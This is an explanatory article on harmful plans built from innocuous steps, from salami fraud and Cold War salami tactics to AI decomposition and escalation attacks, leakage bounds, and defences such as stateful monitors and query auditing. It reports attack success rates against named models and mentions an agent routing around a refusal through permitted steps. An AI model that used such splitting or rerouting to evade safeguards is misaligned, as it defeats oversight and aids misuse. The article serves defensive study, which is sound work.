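# Dangerous plans assembled from individually innocuous steps

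## How a plan can be dangerous when none of its steps is

Some harmful plans consist entirely of steps that look harmless one at a time. A *step* is one action, request or transaction that can be checked against a rule by itself. A *category-level rule* forbids or flags steps by their kind, without naming specific plans. If a rule is applied to each step separately, every step can pass, and the plan can produce the result the rule was meant to prevent. Fraud investigators and diplomats have known about this problem for decades. It now matters for the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) too, because much of that safety depends on such rules, under which an AI system, or a filter around it, refuses certain kinds of requests, such as those for help with malware.

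The usual introductory example is the salami fraud, in which a thief takes slices too thin for anyone to notice. Suppose a bank posts interest to five million accounts every month. At 0.2 per cent a month, a balance of $812.37 earns $1.62474, which the bank has to round because it cannot pay a fraction of a cent. Rounding to the nearest cent goes up about as often as down, so the differences cancel. A dishonest programmer rounds everything down and sends the remainders to a private account. The remainder is half a cent on average, so that account grows by $25,000 a month, or $300,000 a year, while the average customer loses six cents a year, too little to call the bank about.

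Kabay calls this the classic story in *Salami Fraud*, a 2002 column on computer security, but it may not be true. Snopes' *The Salami Technique* retells the best-known version as a legend in which a programmer paid the remainders to an invented account holder named Zwana and was found out when the company decided to honour the last name on its alphabetical list. Snopes also quotes a 1978 account, supposedly real, of an embezzler who took 20 or 30 cents at a time from 300 bank accounts, never more than three times a year from any one of them. That comes to $270 a year at most, so thefts this small are profitable only in very large numbers.

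Frauds that take larger amounts from each victim are better documented. In 1993 a Florida grand jury charged four executives of a car-rental franchise with overbilling at least 47,000 customers by $2 to $15 each. According to Kabay, the billing program added five gallons to the true size of every fuel tank. In 2010 the US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), sued over a larger scheme, alleging that the operators had put a single charge of between 20 cents and $10 on each of more than a million payment cards. ITBusiness.ca's *Millions plundered from unsuspecting consumers in online credit card fraud* reports that the scheme took $9.5 million from 1.35 million cards, or about $7 a card, and that only 78,724 of the charges were noticed, leaving about 94 per cent uncontested.

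Researchers who study the misuse of AI systems have put the general idea into a definition. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, start from a harmful goal *h*, which a user divides into a sequence of requests *q*₁, …, *q*ₖ. Two conditions must hold:

- *q*₁ ∪ … ∪ *q*ₖ ⊨ *h*: the requests together are enough to accomplish the goal;
- *q*ᵢ ⊭ *h* for every *i*: no single request is enough.

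They call this a *decomposition attack*. In the data they use, a goal is split into three to thirteen requests, with a median of seven. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) is a set of 253 test tasks for AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out work by themselves. It has a mean of six pieces per task, and it also requires that no piece contain both the capability and the particulars that make the task harmful.

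A plan can meet the two conditions and still contain a step that is plainly bad on its own. In Pramod and colleagues' worked example, an agent sends a phishing email to collect passwords long before it mails the stolen data to the attacker. The email does not complete the theft, so the plan fits the definition, but any filter with a category for phishing ought to stop it. *Splitting*, in the sense that threatens category-level rules, also requires every step to fall outside every flagged category. The salami fraud meets that test only loosely. Each slice is legally a theft, but it falls outside the cruder category of losses worth complaining about, which is the one people apply in practice.

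### Amounts, functions and knowledge

A forbidden goal can come apart in more than one way, and a remedy that works for one way may be useless for another.

The simplest way to split a plan into innocuous steps is to divide an amount. If a library lets readers photocopy one chapter of a book per visit, a reader can copy a twelve-chapter book in twelve visits. Because the steps are alike, a librarian who keeps a running total for each reader will notice. Salami fraud and keeping cash deposits below the reporting threshold work the same way. All of these can be caught by adding up the amounts, and the hard part is collecting the numbers in one place.

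When the steps of a plan serve different functions, a checker can't detect the plan by adding them up, because no quantity grows with each step. To arrange a surprise party, for example, one friend books a room, another orders a cake for thirty and a third asks the guest of honour to dinner that evening. The guest sees only the dinner invitation. Even someone who saw all three arrangements would recognise the party only if they knew that a room, a cake and an invitation can together make one. A checker therefore needs to know what kinds of plan the steps could form, as well as which steps have been taken.

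Pieces of knowledge may be combined entirely in someone's head. An office announces that the average age of its team of five is 40. Ana leaves, and the next day the office announces that the average age of the remaining four is 38. The five ages add up to 200 and the remaining four to 152, so Ana is 48. Neither average gives her age by itself. To protect it, the office would have to withhold the second average because it had already announced the first, even though a reader who saw only the second couldn't work out her age. The remedy depends on what each reader already knows, which is much harder to track than a total.

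Tests on AI systems cover both of the harder kinds. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) is mostly about knowledge. Its experiment turns each of 600 harmful goals into harmless-looking questions, has a model answer them and then recombines the answers. *Hidden in Plain Sight* is about functions, since its agents carry out tasks piece by piece. In both cases, the plan needs a *composer* to put the separate answers or results back together. The composer can be a person or another model.

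Real schemes combine different kinds of division. The scheme in the FTC's case split an amount into separate charges, and it also divided functions among shell companies, bank accounts, websites that pretended to sell products, toll-free telephone numbers, and office addresses close to those of real merchants. A small firm has most of these things for honest reasons.

That case also shows how widely the steps of a plan can be separated. The operators ran their charges through more than 100 merchant accounts. They used emails offering a fake job as a finance manager to recruit at least 14 people in the United States, whom they paid to form 16 companies and pass the money abroad. The 1978 embezzler spread his slices over time. A user of AI systems can split requests across separate sessions, so that a model answering one question has no record of the last, or across models from different companies,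 so that each company sees only the requests sent to its own model. Each of these separations hides part of the plan from a checker. Dividing the work among people can also hide the plan from the participants themselves.

### Salami tactics

The term "salami tactics" comes from Hungary. In *How we took over Hungary* (1952), an address to a party training course, Mátyás Rákosi described how his Communist Party had gone from 17 per cent of the vote in November 1945 to control of the state. Its main rival, the Smallholders' Party, had won 56 per cent. In March 1946, after more than 40,000 workers demonstrated in Budapest, the Smallholders agreed to expel 21 of their own deputies, and under further pressure they went on expelling members singly and in groups. "This work we called 'Salami Tactics'", Rákosi said. The party's economic demands grew the same way. It asked for state control of the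 banks, and later for nationalisation of the largest ones. Nationalisation of industry followed in four or five phases. Rákosi explained that modest opening claims kept opponents from joining forces, and that the party discussed its final aim only in its own meetings because open talk of it would have alarmed its coalition partners.

It is uncertain who coined the phrase. Rákosi has had most of the credit since April 1952, when Time magazine reported his account, with an image of cutting "thin slice after thin slice". But in saying "we called", he did not claim to have coined it, and the translation in *Salami and Reparations* is even vaguer: "In those days this was called 'salami tactics'". The historian Norman Stone suggested that the term may have come from Zoltán Pfeiffer, an anti-communist opponent.

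The economist Thomas Schelling applied the idea to deterrence in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. His example is a child who is told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, with no more of him under water than before. Then he wades a little deeper each time, until his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. Schelling argued that this works because most commitments are vague in detail. If there is no sharp line between a minor trespass and a major one, an intruder can start with a trespass too small to provoke a response and increase it by degrees too small to notice.

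Richard Maass modeled this formally in *Salami Tactics* (2021). A state makes a small change without its rival's consent, and the rival decides whether to accept it or retaliate. The rival should accept if retaliating would hurt it more than losing the influence it expects to save, now and in future. A government that expects ten more such changes therefore has reason to resist the first. Cardholders in the FTC's case faced a similar choice, but complaining about a $7 charge was more trouble than it was worth, and each card was charged only once, so they had no later charges to prevent. Only someone who could see the charges on many cards had a reason to act.

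"Salami tactics do not always work", Schelling added, and he advised the defender to be a little unpredictable, since loopholes are less inviting when a country sometimes reacts where it need not. Kabay similarly advises banks to use random audits, which may turn up a pattern of small discrepancies. Both remedies rely on a step looking wrong when someone examines it closely. An auditor could spot a false charge of $7 this way, but would find nothing wrong with the order for a birthday cake.

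### Splitting and escalation

Schelling's child ends up swimming, which is the forbidden act, and anyone who looks at the water at the right moment can see it without knowing what came before. Some attempts to misuse AI systems escalate in the same way. A user starts with innocent questions and leads the conversation, turn by turn, to an output that the system would have refused to produce at the start. Escalation can defeat a system's training, but because it ends in a forbidden output, a filter that checks outputs may catch it.

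Splitting leaves no such moment, because whoever combines the pieces into the forbidden whole does so outside the conversation, possibly weeks later. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) points out that an attacker who splits a task doesn't need a jailbreak, a trick that makes a model ignore its safety training, because each request is harmless and the model rightly answers it. Training a model to refuse harmful requests more reliably is therefore a sensible defence against escalation but does little about splitting. The prospects for defence are better when one agent carries out all the steps itself, because its record then contains the whole plan, even if no single entry reveals it.

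### Why rules go by categories

Designers use categories of behaviour, even though splitting a plan can get around them, because nobody can list all the dangerous plans. Pramod and colleagues note that the set of all harmful goals is unknowable in advance, so any safety specification written as policies or rules is incomplete. But a designer who cannot imagine every scheme for stealing from a company's computers can still forbid breaking into computers, and that rule stops all the schemes that involve a break-in, including those nobody has thought of.

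The list of behaviours protects against every dangerous plan, foreseen or not, only if every such plan contains at least one listed step. Safety plans seldom state this condition. Someone who splits a goal into smaller steps is looking for a plan that contains no listed step. Designers can make such plans rarer by adding to the list, but the additions soon cover ordinary work. For example, a rule that flags every question about network security will stop far more administrators than intruders.

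The condition gets harder to meet as planners improve, because a planner that can examine more routes to a goal is more likely to find one that avoids every listed kind of step. The planner may be a person using an AI system or the AI system itself. If it is the AI system, no one has to intend any evasion. An agent that is refused at one step and looks for another way to finish its task is doing ordinary problem-solving, but the route it chooses may consist of permitted steps and still lead to the result the refusal was meant to prevent.

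There are four main views on what to do about the gap between harmless steps and a dangerous plan: that rules on single steps cannot close it, that rules can judge whole histories of steps, that the law can forbid splitting a plan into such steps, and that we should constrain the planner. How well each view holds up depends on whether the steps really look harmless, whether anyone can connect them in time, and how much connecting them harms innocent people.

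## The view that judging steps one at a time cannot work

A rule applied to one step at a time has to treat a step the same way wherever it occurs. If honest people and wrongdoers both need the step, the rule must either forbid it to everyone or allow it to everyone. On this view, neither classifying steps more accurately nor forbidding more categories can solve the problem, because the difference between the honest plan and the harmful one lies outside the step.

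*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that agents can be safe separately but unsafe together, using only three capabilities and one condition. Suppose that anyone with capabilities A and B can obtain a forbidden capability C, and that neither A nor B is enough alone. An agent with only A passes a safety check, and so does an agent with only B, but together they can obtain C. The proof depends on C requiring both A and B. If each capability led to others by itself, pooling would add nothing, because one of the two agents could already reach anything that the pair could. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) extends the point to computer programs in general. Someone who knew that each agent was safe in isolation would still not know what a group of them could compute.

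These proofs show that the failure is possible, which few people would dispute after the example of Ana's age, but not how much a wrongdoer gains from each permitted step or what would have to be given up to prevent that gain. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) quantifies both and presents the strongest version of the view.

### Forcing an answer and inferring it

Glukhov and colleagues distinguish two kinds of adversary. A *security adversary* wants the system to produce a forbidden output. Each request has a set of forbidden outputs, and the adversary scores 1 if the answer is in that set and 0 otherwise. The system is secure if no request lets the adversary score 1. Someone who uses a jailbreak is a security adversary, and a filter that recognises forbidden outputs can stop the attack.

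An *inferential adversary* wants the answer to a forbidden question but doesn't need the system to state it. The adversary starts with some belief about the answer and revises it using the answers to permitted questions. The reader who worked out Ana's age from two office averages did this. The office never announced her age, so a filter that blocked announcements of individuals' ages would not have stopped the reader.

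The distinction matters because testers usually count how often an attack extracts a forbidden output, and a system could get a perfect score on such a test while still giving users all the information the test was meant to protect. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that "robustness provides a false sense of safety". They compare the situation with early attempts to protect privacy by deleting names from records, which failed because a combination of ordinary details could still identify a person. They also borrow mathematics from differential privacy, a way of limiting what published statistics reveal about any one individual.

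### Measuring a leak

If success is a matter of belief, a tester needs to measure the change in belief. Let *p*₀ be the adversary's confidence in the correct answer to the forbidden question before talking to the system, and *p*₁ the confidence afterwards. The *impermissible information leakage* is

*p*₁ × log(*p*₁ / *p*₀).

Someone who has no idea how to answer a forbidden multiple-choice question with four options gives each option 25 per cent. If a few permitted answers raise their confidence in the correct option to 75 per cent, the leakage is 0.75 × ln 3, or about 0.82. If they become certain, it is ln 4, or about 1.39, which is the maximum for anyone starting from 25 per cent.

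The logarithm alone would be a poor measure of danger, because it depends only on the ratio of the two beliefs. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 would count the same as a rise from 0.001 to 0.009, since both are ninefold. But someone whose belief is 0.9 practically knows the answer, while someone whose belief is 0.009 is still guessing. Multiplying the logarithm by the final belief gives a leakage of 1.98 in the first case and 0.02 in the second.

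An AI system can answer the same question in different ways, so Glukhov and colleagues average the leakage over all the answers it might give. They count only movement towards forbidden conclusions. An answer that makes a user certain of something harmless adds nothing to the total, even if it teaches them a great deal.

### What a guarantee costs

Suppose a company wants to guarantee that nobody can learn more than a fixed amount about a forbidden subject. It can't check every combination of questions that a user might ask, because there are far too many. It can try to limit what each single answer leaks and work out the total from there. If no single answer leaks more than ε, then after *k* interactions

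total leakage ≤ *k*ε + *D*,

where *D* measures how much the answers depend on one another once the answer to the forbidden question is fixed. The proof adds one answer at a time. What a new answer leaks to someone who already holds the earlier ones is at most what it would leak by itself, plus a term for its dependence on them.

In some cases *D* is zero and the leaks add up, for example when everything the system outputs follows from a single true value that the adversary wants. *D* is large for the office averages. If the colleagues' ages are unrelated, the average of the four who stayed reveals nothing about Ana, and the average of all five reveals only a little. Both averages could pass a strict limit on single answers, but together they give her age exactly. The figures below assume *D* is zero, so they describe a favourable case for the defender.

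To keep each answer's leakage below ε, Glukhov and colleagues adapt a method that survey researchers use to protect respondents. The system gives its real answer with probability *t* and otherwise returns something safe, such as an empty reply. The safe value of *t* is ε divided by the leakage of the worst single answer, or 1 if that ratio is above 1.

Suppose the company will tolerate a total leakage of 0.5 over 100 interactions, about enough to raise someone's confidence from 25 to 59 per cent. Each answer may then leak 0.5 / 100 = 0.005, enough to raise it from 25 to about 25.5 per cent. If the worst single answer would leak 0.5, then *t* = 0.005 / 0.5 = 0.01, so the system may give a real answer 1 per cent of the time, or on average once in the 100 interactions.

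Honest users get empty replies just as often. If those replies are worthless to them, the system keeps 1 per cent of its usefulness wherever the company applies the method. The result depends heavily on the inputs. With a limit of ten interactions instead of 100, the system could answer 10 per cent of the time, and if the worst answer leaked only 0.005, it could always answer. But a company guarding against patient adversaries has to plan for many interactions, and *t* shrinks in proportion.

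Random silence is a crude defence, and one might hope for a cleverer one. Glukhov and colleagues therefore prove a limit that applies to every mechanism that holds single answers to ε. What an honest user can learn from a reply is at most the sum of three amounts:

- ε itself;
- the uncertainty that the user would still have about their own question if someone told them the answer to the forbidden one;
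- whatever the reply teaches about permitted answers to the forbidden question.

Suppose Ana's age is forbidden knowledge, and a colleague wants to know how many candles to put on her cake. Anyone who knew her age would know the number of candles, so the middle amount is zero and the colleague can learn almost nothing beyond ε. Ana's age has no bearing on when the office opens, so the limit allows a full answer to a visitor who wants to know the opening hours. Each user's limit is the smallest sum across all forbidden questions and adversaries, so adding forbidden questions can tighten the limit but never loosen it. The limit most affects people whose honest work overlaps with dangerous knowledge, such as medical researchers and network administrators.

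### An experiment from 2024

Glukhov and colleagues tested the idea with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for knowledge of dangerous subjects. They kept the 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions marked unsafe by a *guard model*, a classifier that labels a single request or answer safe or unsafe. Small models played the adversary. Each could ask a much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, six questions of its own in two rounds of three, while the guard model screened both the questions and the replies. For comparison, the same small models tried PAIR, a known jailbreak method that aims to get a clear answer to the forbidden question itself.

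| Adversary and method | Leakage, biology | Leakage, chemistry | Flags per attack (biology / chemistry) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, splitting | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.34 / 0.30 |
| Mistral-7B, jailbreak | 0.43 | 0.32 | 1.15 / 2.07 |
| Llama-8B, splitting | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.03 / 0.11 |
| Llama-8B, jailbreak | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.13 / 0.58 |

Splitting leaked more in all four comparisons, though the difference for Mistral in chemistry could easily be due to chance. It also set off the guard model less often. The published version of the paper, *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025), used 744 questions, including some on computer security, and more models on both sides. Splitting again did better than the jailbreak, even against a model that had undergone "unlearning", training meant to remove dangerous knowledge.

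These models are far behind current ones, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. Subject experts didn't consider the questions explicitly dangerous, and picking one of several options is much easier than carrying out a plan. Still, a few permitted answers gave a small model information that the guard model would have blocked it from requesting directly. The experiment didn't test the bound on total leakage or the method of random silence.

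### The salami theorem

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Salami Slicing Threat*, offer what looks like an even stronger result. Their subject is escalation rather than splitting, but the theorem applies to any system that judges each request by the harm it adds. They imagine a perfect measure of the harm in a conversation, and a model that refuses a request if it would add more harm than a set threshold and answers it otherwise. They then assume an opening request and a fixed amount τ, greater than zero, such that in every conversation beginning with that request, some further request adds more than τ but less than the threshold. It follows that a user can reach any level of harm without being refused.

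In the proof, the user keeps choosing requests of the kind the premise guarantees, each of which adds more than τ. If the threshold is 1, τ is 0.1 and the target is 50, a little over 500 requests are enough to reach it.

The theorem assumes that a user can always find an acceptable request that adds at least some fixed minimum amount. Someone who defends rules on single steps would dispute this premise. They would say that acceptable requests run out as a conversation approaches something forbidden, so that each remaining request either adds almost nothing or is bad enough to refuse. Without the fixed minimum, the conclusion fails. If successive requests can add only 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on, the total never reaches 0.2.

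The premise can't hold on the scale that Zhang and colleagues use in their experiments, where harm runs from 1 to 10. With τ at 0.5, a conversation that starts at 1 has no room left to rise after 18 steps. For practical purposes, a weaker premise would be enough, that acceptable requests remain available until the harm is serious. Whether that is true of a particular model has to be tested by experiment, and Zhang and colleagues describe the theorem as "a conceptual framework". Their experiments support the weaker premise for several models. Against GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, 87 per cent of their attempts succeeded on one standard set of harmful requests.

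They also assume that a model judges only what the latest request adds. To check this, they looked inside Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model from 2023, during 50 attacks. In 96 per cent of the attacks, a component that earlier research had linked to safety gave the last message the most attention. Results from one old model are weak evidence for a claim about AI systems in general.

But the same paper also proves that a model can stop the attack completely by rereading all the requests each time, if the harm of a series of requests is roughly the harm of the whole series read as one message. The model will then refuse before the total harm reaches its threshold. In practice, this defence cut the success rate against GPT-4o from 87 to 48 per cent, and from 91 to 65 per cent for a version of the attack that adapts to the model's replies. Either the harms didn't add up as the theorem requires, or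 GPT-4o, which also did the rereading, was a poor judge of them. Zhang and colleagues found no refusals when they tried the defence on 52 harmless requests. Rereading the whole history therefore helped considerably, at least when it was all in one conversation.

### Better models give better pieces

The leakage bound treats the system's answers as given, but models keep improving, and a better model also gives better answers to harmless questions. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao and colleagues ask how far this improvement carries over to harmful plans.

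They compare two probabilities. The *deployed risk*, *R*, is the chance that a composer who gets a real model's answers to *k* permitted questions will put together something forbidden. The *reference risk*, *R*\*, is the same chance if the answers come from an ideal model that has learned the patterns in its training data perfectly. The real model predicts such answers less well than the ideal one, and the average shortfall per answer is its *excess loss*, Δ. Liao and colleagues prove that

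|*R* − *R*\*| ≤ √(*k*Δ / 2).

The excess loss is a kind of distance between the real model and the ideal one. The distances for separate answers add up to *k*Δ, and combining the answers can't increase that total. By Pinsker's inequality, the total limits how much the two probabilities can differ.

Suppose a goal is split into five questions and the reference risk is 0.6. If the excess loss Δ is 0.01, the real model's risk can differ from the reference risk by at most about 0.16, so it lies between 0.44 and 0.76. If a better model brings Δ down to 0.001, the range narrows to between 0.55 and 0.65. At a Δ of 0.4, the limit on the difference is 1, which rules out nothing. Over a 200-word answer, a Δ of 0.4 is an excess loss of only 0.002 per word, so the bound may place no useful limit on the risk for long answers.

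Risk need not rise as models improve, because the bound works in both directions. A model whose risk is above the reference level could become safer as it gets closer to the ideal. Liao and colleagues note that if the training data lacks the ingredients of a harmful plan, the reference risk is zero and improvement pushes the real risk towards zero as well. The bound also sets no meaningful minimum for the risk of a model that refuses often. The ideal model answers as its training data would suggest, while developers deliberately train real models to refuse some requests, so a model that refuses often is far from the ideal and has a large Δ.

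Liao and colleagues tested the underlying mechanism on a harmless task. They took 100 sets of instructions from the how-to site WikiHow, broke each into separate facts, and trained small models on text that contained the facts but not the instructions. Wider models assigned the missing instructions a higher probability. Scattered facts can therefore help a model reconstruct instructions it has never seen, at least in this small, artificial setting.

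The larger comparison used the 600 harmful goals mentioned earlier, 50 from each of 12 fields. A single model, stripped of its tendency to refuse, split each goal into five questions and recombined the answers. Only the model that answered the questions changed. Eight models each gave 3,000 answers, and a separate model judged how often they had refused.

| Model | No refusal (%) | Partial refusal (%) | Full refusal (%) |
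|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 98.6 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.8 | 4.5 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.7 | 4.1 | 1.2 |
| Gemma3-1B | 94.6 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemma3-12B | 85.6 | 11.2 | 3.2 |
| Gemma3-27B | 85.9 | 8.7 | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.0 | 19.2 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 84.0 | 5.0 | 11.1 |
| All models | 89.7 | 7.2 | 3.2 |

Four judge models then compared the combined answers in pairs and chose the one that would help more with the original goal. In both the Gemma and Qwen families, the larger models tended to beat the smallest, even though the larger ones had refused more often. A small model that answers almost everything can still be of little use to a composer because its answers are poor.

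The two commercial models show why the kind of refusal matters. DeepSeek-Chat refused outright more often than any other model, which left the composer with less to work with, and it did comparatively badly in the pairs. GPT-5.2, an earlier OpenAI model, seldom refused outright but gave the most partial refusals, typically declining the harmful purpose and then offering general guidance on a legitimate version of the task. Such a reply looks responsible on its own, but a composer can ignore the refusal and use the guidance. GPT-5.2 remained among the more useful models for the attack.

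The judges often disagreed, so the rankings are less secure than the refusal rates. When they compared GPT-5.2 with Qwen3-32B, all four agreed on only about a fifth of the goals. Liao and colleagues also had judges score each answer separately on a scale from 0 to 1, but the models all averaged between about 0.85 and 0.98, which leaves little room to tell them apart. No human experts checked the results. The study also didn't compare splitting with asking for the forbidden thing directly, so it can't show how much a wrongdoer gains by splitting.

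### Guarantees, composers and memory

Critics of this view have good replies, and the simplest concerns the 1 per cent figure. A guarantee requires that figure, but it doesn't predict what would happen without one. If an unprotected system's worst answer leaks 0.5, the bound allows a total leakage of 50 over 100 interactions, yet someone who starts at 25 per cent can't gain more than 1.39 before they are certain. The bound is so loose because it treats every answer as if it leaked as much as the worst one and taught something new, whereas real answers repeat each other and mostly have nothing to do with the forbidden question. The unprotected system may still be unsafe, since a gain of 1.39 is complete success for the adversary, but the bound doesn't show how many questions that would take.

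In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) prove that if each query leaks *I* bits about what the attacker wants to know, getting the error rate down to *e* takes at least log(1/*e*) / *I* queries. At 0.005 bits per query, an attacker who will accept an error rate of 1 per cent needs at least 1,329 queries. In tests on seven models, attacks took about a thousand queries when the attacker saw only the text of the answers, and a few dozen when the attacker could also read the model's full reasoning. Those tests were about jailbreaks, hidden instructions and the recovery of deleted knowledge, so the numbers may not apply to dangerous plans split into innocuous steps. They do suggest that a company can make an attack much slower by controlling what it shows.

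The leakage bound also allows for a composer who draws every inference that the answers permit. Real composers often fail. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, had an open model split 491 forbidden programming tasks, send the pieces to another model and assemble the results. With one attempt at each task, the method worked for 262. In the rest, some piece of code didn't work or the pieces didn't fit together. A composer who already knows a lot also has less to gain. Someone who is already 80 per cent sure of a forbidden answer can add at most 0.22 to the leakage. The people who gain most from splitting are those who can combine answers but couldn't have produced them, and their number depends on how good the freely available models are.

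The case against single-step rules is weakest where Glukhov and colleagues assume that the system can't take answers from earlier sessions into account. The company that runs it can keep records, and Liao and colleagues themselves propose searching past requests for related ones. A company that kept a running total of leakage for each customer could do far better than random silence. Suppose it allows a total of 0.5, and a customer asks 98 questions whose answers leak nothing and two whose answers leak 0.2 each. If the leaks simply add up, the customer gets 100 answers instead of one, and only a third question that leaks 0.2 would be refused. But this requires estimating how much each answer leaks, which is much harder for open questions than for multiple-choice ones.

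Records help only if they group the requests that belong to the same plan. As *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* points out, a monitor that read everything every agent reads would make the problem easier, but the agents may belong to different parties. Even within one company, a wrongdoer can use several accounts. Sun and colleagues prove that even a defender who has the complete history of all requests, and knows exactly what each answer is good for, can't tell whether separate accounts are pooling their answers, because the records would look the same either way. When attackers are indistinguishable from honest newcomers, the company can stop more attacks only by wrongly blocking more honest users who ask for the same things. If honest users come back in groups that the company can recognise, such as the staff of one hospital, a request from an unknown account stands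 out. The company can then stop nearly all attacks with little disruption to its regular users, as long as attackers can't try again after a refusal.

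## The view that rules can judge whole histories

Defenders of category-level rules can reply that the categories are sound and the mistake is applying them to single steps. Many people read confidential files and send email as part of their work, but a company may reasonably forbid staff to send email once they have read such a file. "Sending after reading" is also a category, one that covers histories, or ordered sequences of steps. The company can forbid it without foreseeing which email someone might send or why.

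### Monitors that keep a record

To apply such a rule, the company needs a *stateful monitor*, which keeps a record of earlier steps and judges each new one together with them. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out what monitors of this kind can do. His monitor sees every step that a program is about to take and can stop the program. It has no information about the future, or about what the program would have done in other circumstances. Schneider proved that it can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

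- whether a history breaks the rule depends on that history alone;
- once a history breaks the rule, no later step can put things right;
- every breach shows up after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call a rule like this a *safety property*, which requires that some definite bad thing never happens. A rule that every paying customer must eventually get service is not a safety property. However long a customer has waited, the service may still come, so there is never a point at which the monitor should step in. Adding a limit of 100 steps makes it a safety property, because the rule is then broken as soon as the 100th step passes without service.

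These conditions do not limit a rule to single steps. Basin and colleagues (2012) note that the class includes rules that grant or refuse access according to a user's history. If a forbidden plan leaves a recognisable pattern in the record, a monitor can in principle stop the step that would complete it, even if that step is harmless in every other setting.

The monitor doesn't have to store the whole record. Schneider describes it as a *security automaton*, a device that is always in one of several states and changes state according to the step it sees. The rule against sending after reading needs two states:

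| Current state | Program tries to read the file | Program tries to send a message |
|---|---|---|
| File not yet read | Allow, and change to "file read" | Allow |
| File read | Allow | Stop the program |

Suppose a program sends a message, reads the file and tries to send the same message again. The automaton allows the first message and stops the second. A rule applied to each step separately would have to allow both or stop both.

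Some rules need more memory. To catch a salami fraud, for example, a bank must keep a running total for every account that receives money. Schneider thought that practical security rules would seldom need much storage. He also showed that automata are easy to combine, because a monitor can run several at once and stop the program when any of them detects a violation. A company can therefore add forbidden patterns one at a time as it learns of them.

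The first condition excludes an important group of rules, those about what a message reveals. The message "the meeting is at noon" gives away a secret only if it would have been different had the secret been different, and a record of what happened doesn't show whether it would have been. A monitor can only enforce a stricter rule, such as allowing no messages after a program has read the secret. Schneider points out that a stricter rule always prevents the original breach but may also stop harmless behaviour; the strictest rule would stop every program from running.

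### The Chinese Wall

Long before anyone tried to program it, financial firms had a rule that depended on an analyst's history. An analyst who had seen one client's confidential plans could not advise that client's competitor. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) turned this into a rule for computers. Each company's files form a dataset, and the datasets of competing companies form a *conflict of interest class*. An employee may open a file if she has already opened a file in the same dataset, or if she has opened nothing in the file's conflict of interest class.

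In their example, the computer holds files on Bank-A, Oil Company-A and Oil Company-B. A new analyst may open any of them first. Once she opens one oil company's file, the system will refuse her the other's, though she may still open Bank-A's. The system keeps a table of which files each person has opened and checks it at every new request.

Brewer and Nash compared this with the older military approach, which gives each person a fixed list of permissions. Suppose an analyst falls ill and her manager wants a colleague to take over one of her clients. This is safe only if the colleague has never opened a competitor's files. The manager can't check that from the colleague's list of permissions, because it doesn't record which files he has opened.

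The wall constrains even an honest firm. A firm that advises five competing car makers needs at least five analysts. If all five have also chosen to work on Oil Company-A, none of them can open Oil Company-B's files.

Two people can also get around the wall by working together. Suppose one analyst works on Oil Company-A and Bank-A, and another on Oil Company-B and Bank-A. The first copies facts about Oil Company-A into the bank's files, where the second reads them. Both have opened only files the rule allows, but the second now has inside knowledge of two competitors. Brewer and Nash therefore added a rule that nobody may write to one company's dataset while able to read confidential information in another's. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, objected that this leaves people hardly able to write anything, and proposed adding more walls instead.

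### Two totals and a salary

The Chinese Wall treats any two competitors' files as a dangerous combination, whatever they contain. Database managers often want a more precise rule that refuses an answer only if combining it with earlier answers would reveal a secret.

Suppose a firm lets its staff ask for the total salary of any group, but not for any one person's salary. The ten people in a department together earn 620,000, and nine of them together earn 550,000. Anyone who asks for both totals can subtract to find that the tenth person earns 70,000. Banning questions about small groups would not prevent this, because the same subtraction works with groups of 1,000 and 999.

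*Query auditing* is the obvious remedy. Before each answer, an auditor, usually a program, checks whether that answer combined with all earlier ones would reveal something forbidden, and refuses if it would. In the salary example, the auditor would answer whichever question came first and refuse the other.

Subtraction is easy to check, but answers can combine in less obvious ways. Shmatikov's university lecture *Query Auditing* gives a set of equations that one can read as a puzzle about four patients. Exactly one of Ben, Cara and Dan has a certain disease. So does exactly one of Cara and Eve, and exactly one of Ben and Eve. If Eve were healthy, both Ben and Cara would have the disease, which contradicts the first count. So Eve has it, Ben and Cara don't, and Dan does. The three counts together reveal all four diagnoses. If the same three totals had been sums of money that could take any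 value, including negative ones, they would not have revealed anyone's amount. The auditor therefore has to consider what values each secret could take, as well as which questions people have asked.

With thousands of patients and questions, this can take too long. Jonsson and Krokhin (2008) determined which types of statistical question an auditor can check efficiently. For all the other types, if a plausible conjecture holds, the problem is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large case. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, add that if users can phrase questions freely enough, there may be no procedure at all for deciding whether two questions together single someone out.

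A refusal can itself reveal private information. In another of Shmatikov's examples, three numbers add up to 15. They could be the days of sick leave that three colleagues took. Someone who knows the total asks an auditor for the largest number. An answer of 8 would not show who had taken the eight days. The answer would reveal anyone's number only if it were 5, because then all three must have taken five days. If the auditor refuses only when an answer would reveal someone's number, its refusal therefore shows that each colleague took five days.

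The auditor can fix this by using only the questions and the earlier answers, not the secret, to decide whether to respond. The person asking already has those questions and answers, so they could have predicted a refusal and learn nothing from it. But the auditor must then refuse to give the largest number whenever the total is 15, even if the three colleagues took two, five and eight days and the answer would have been harmless.

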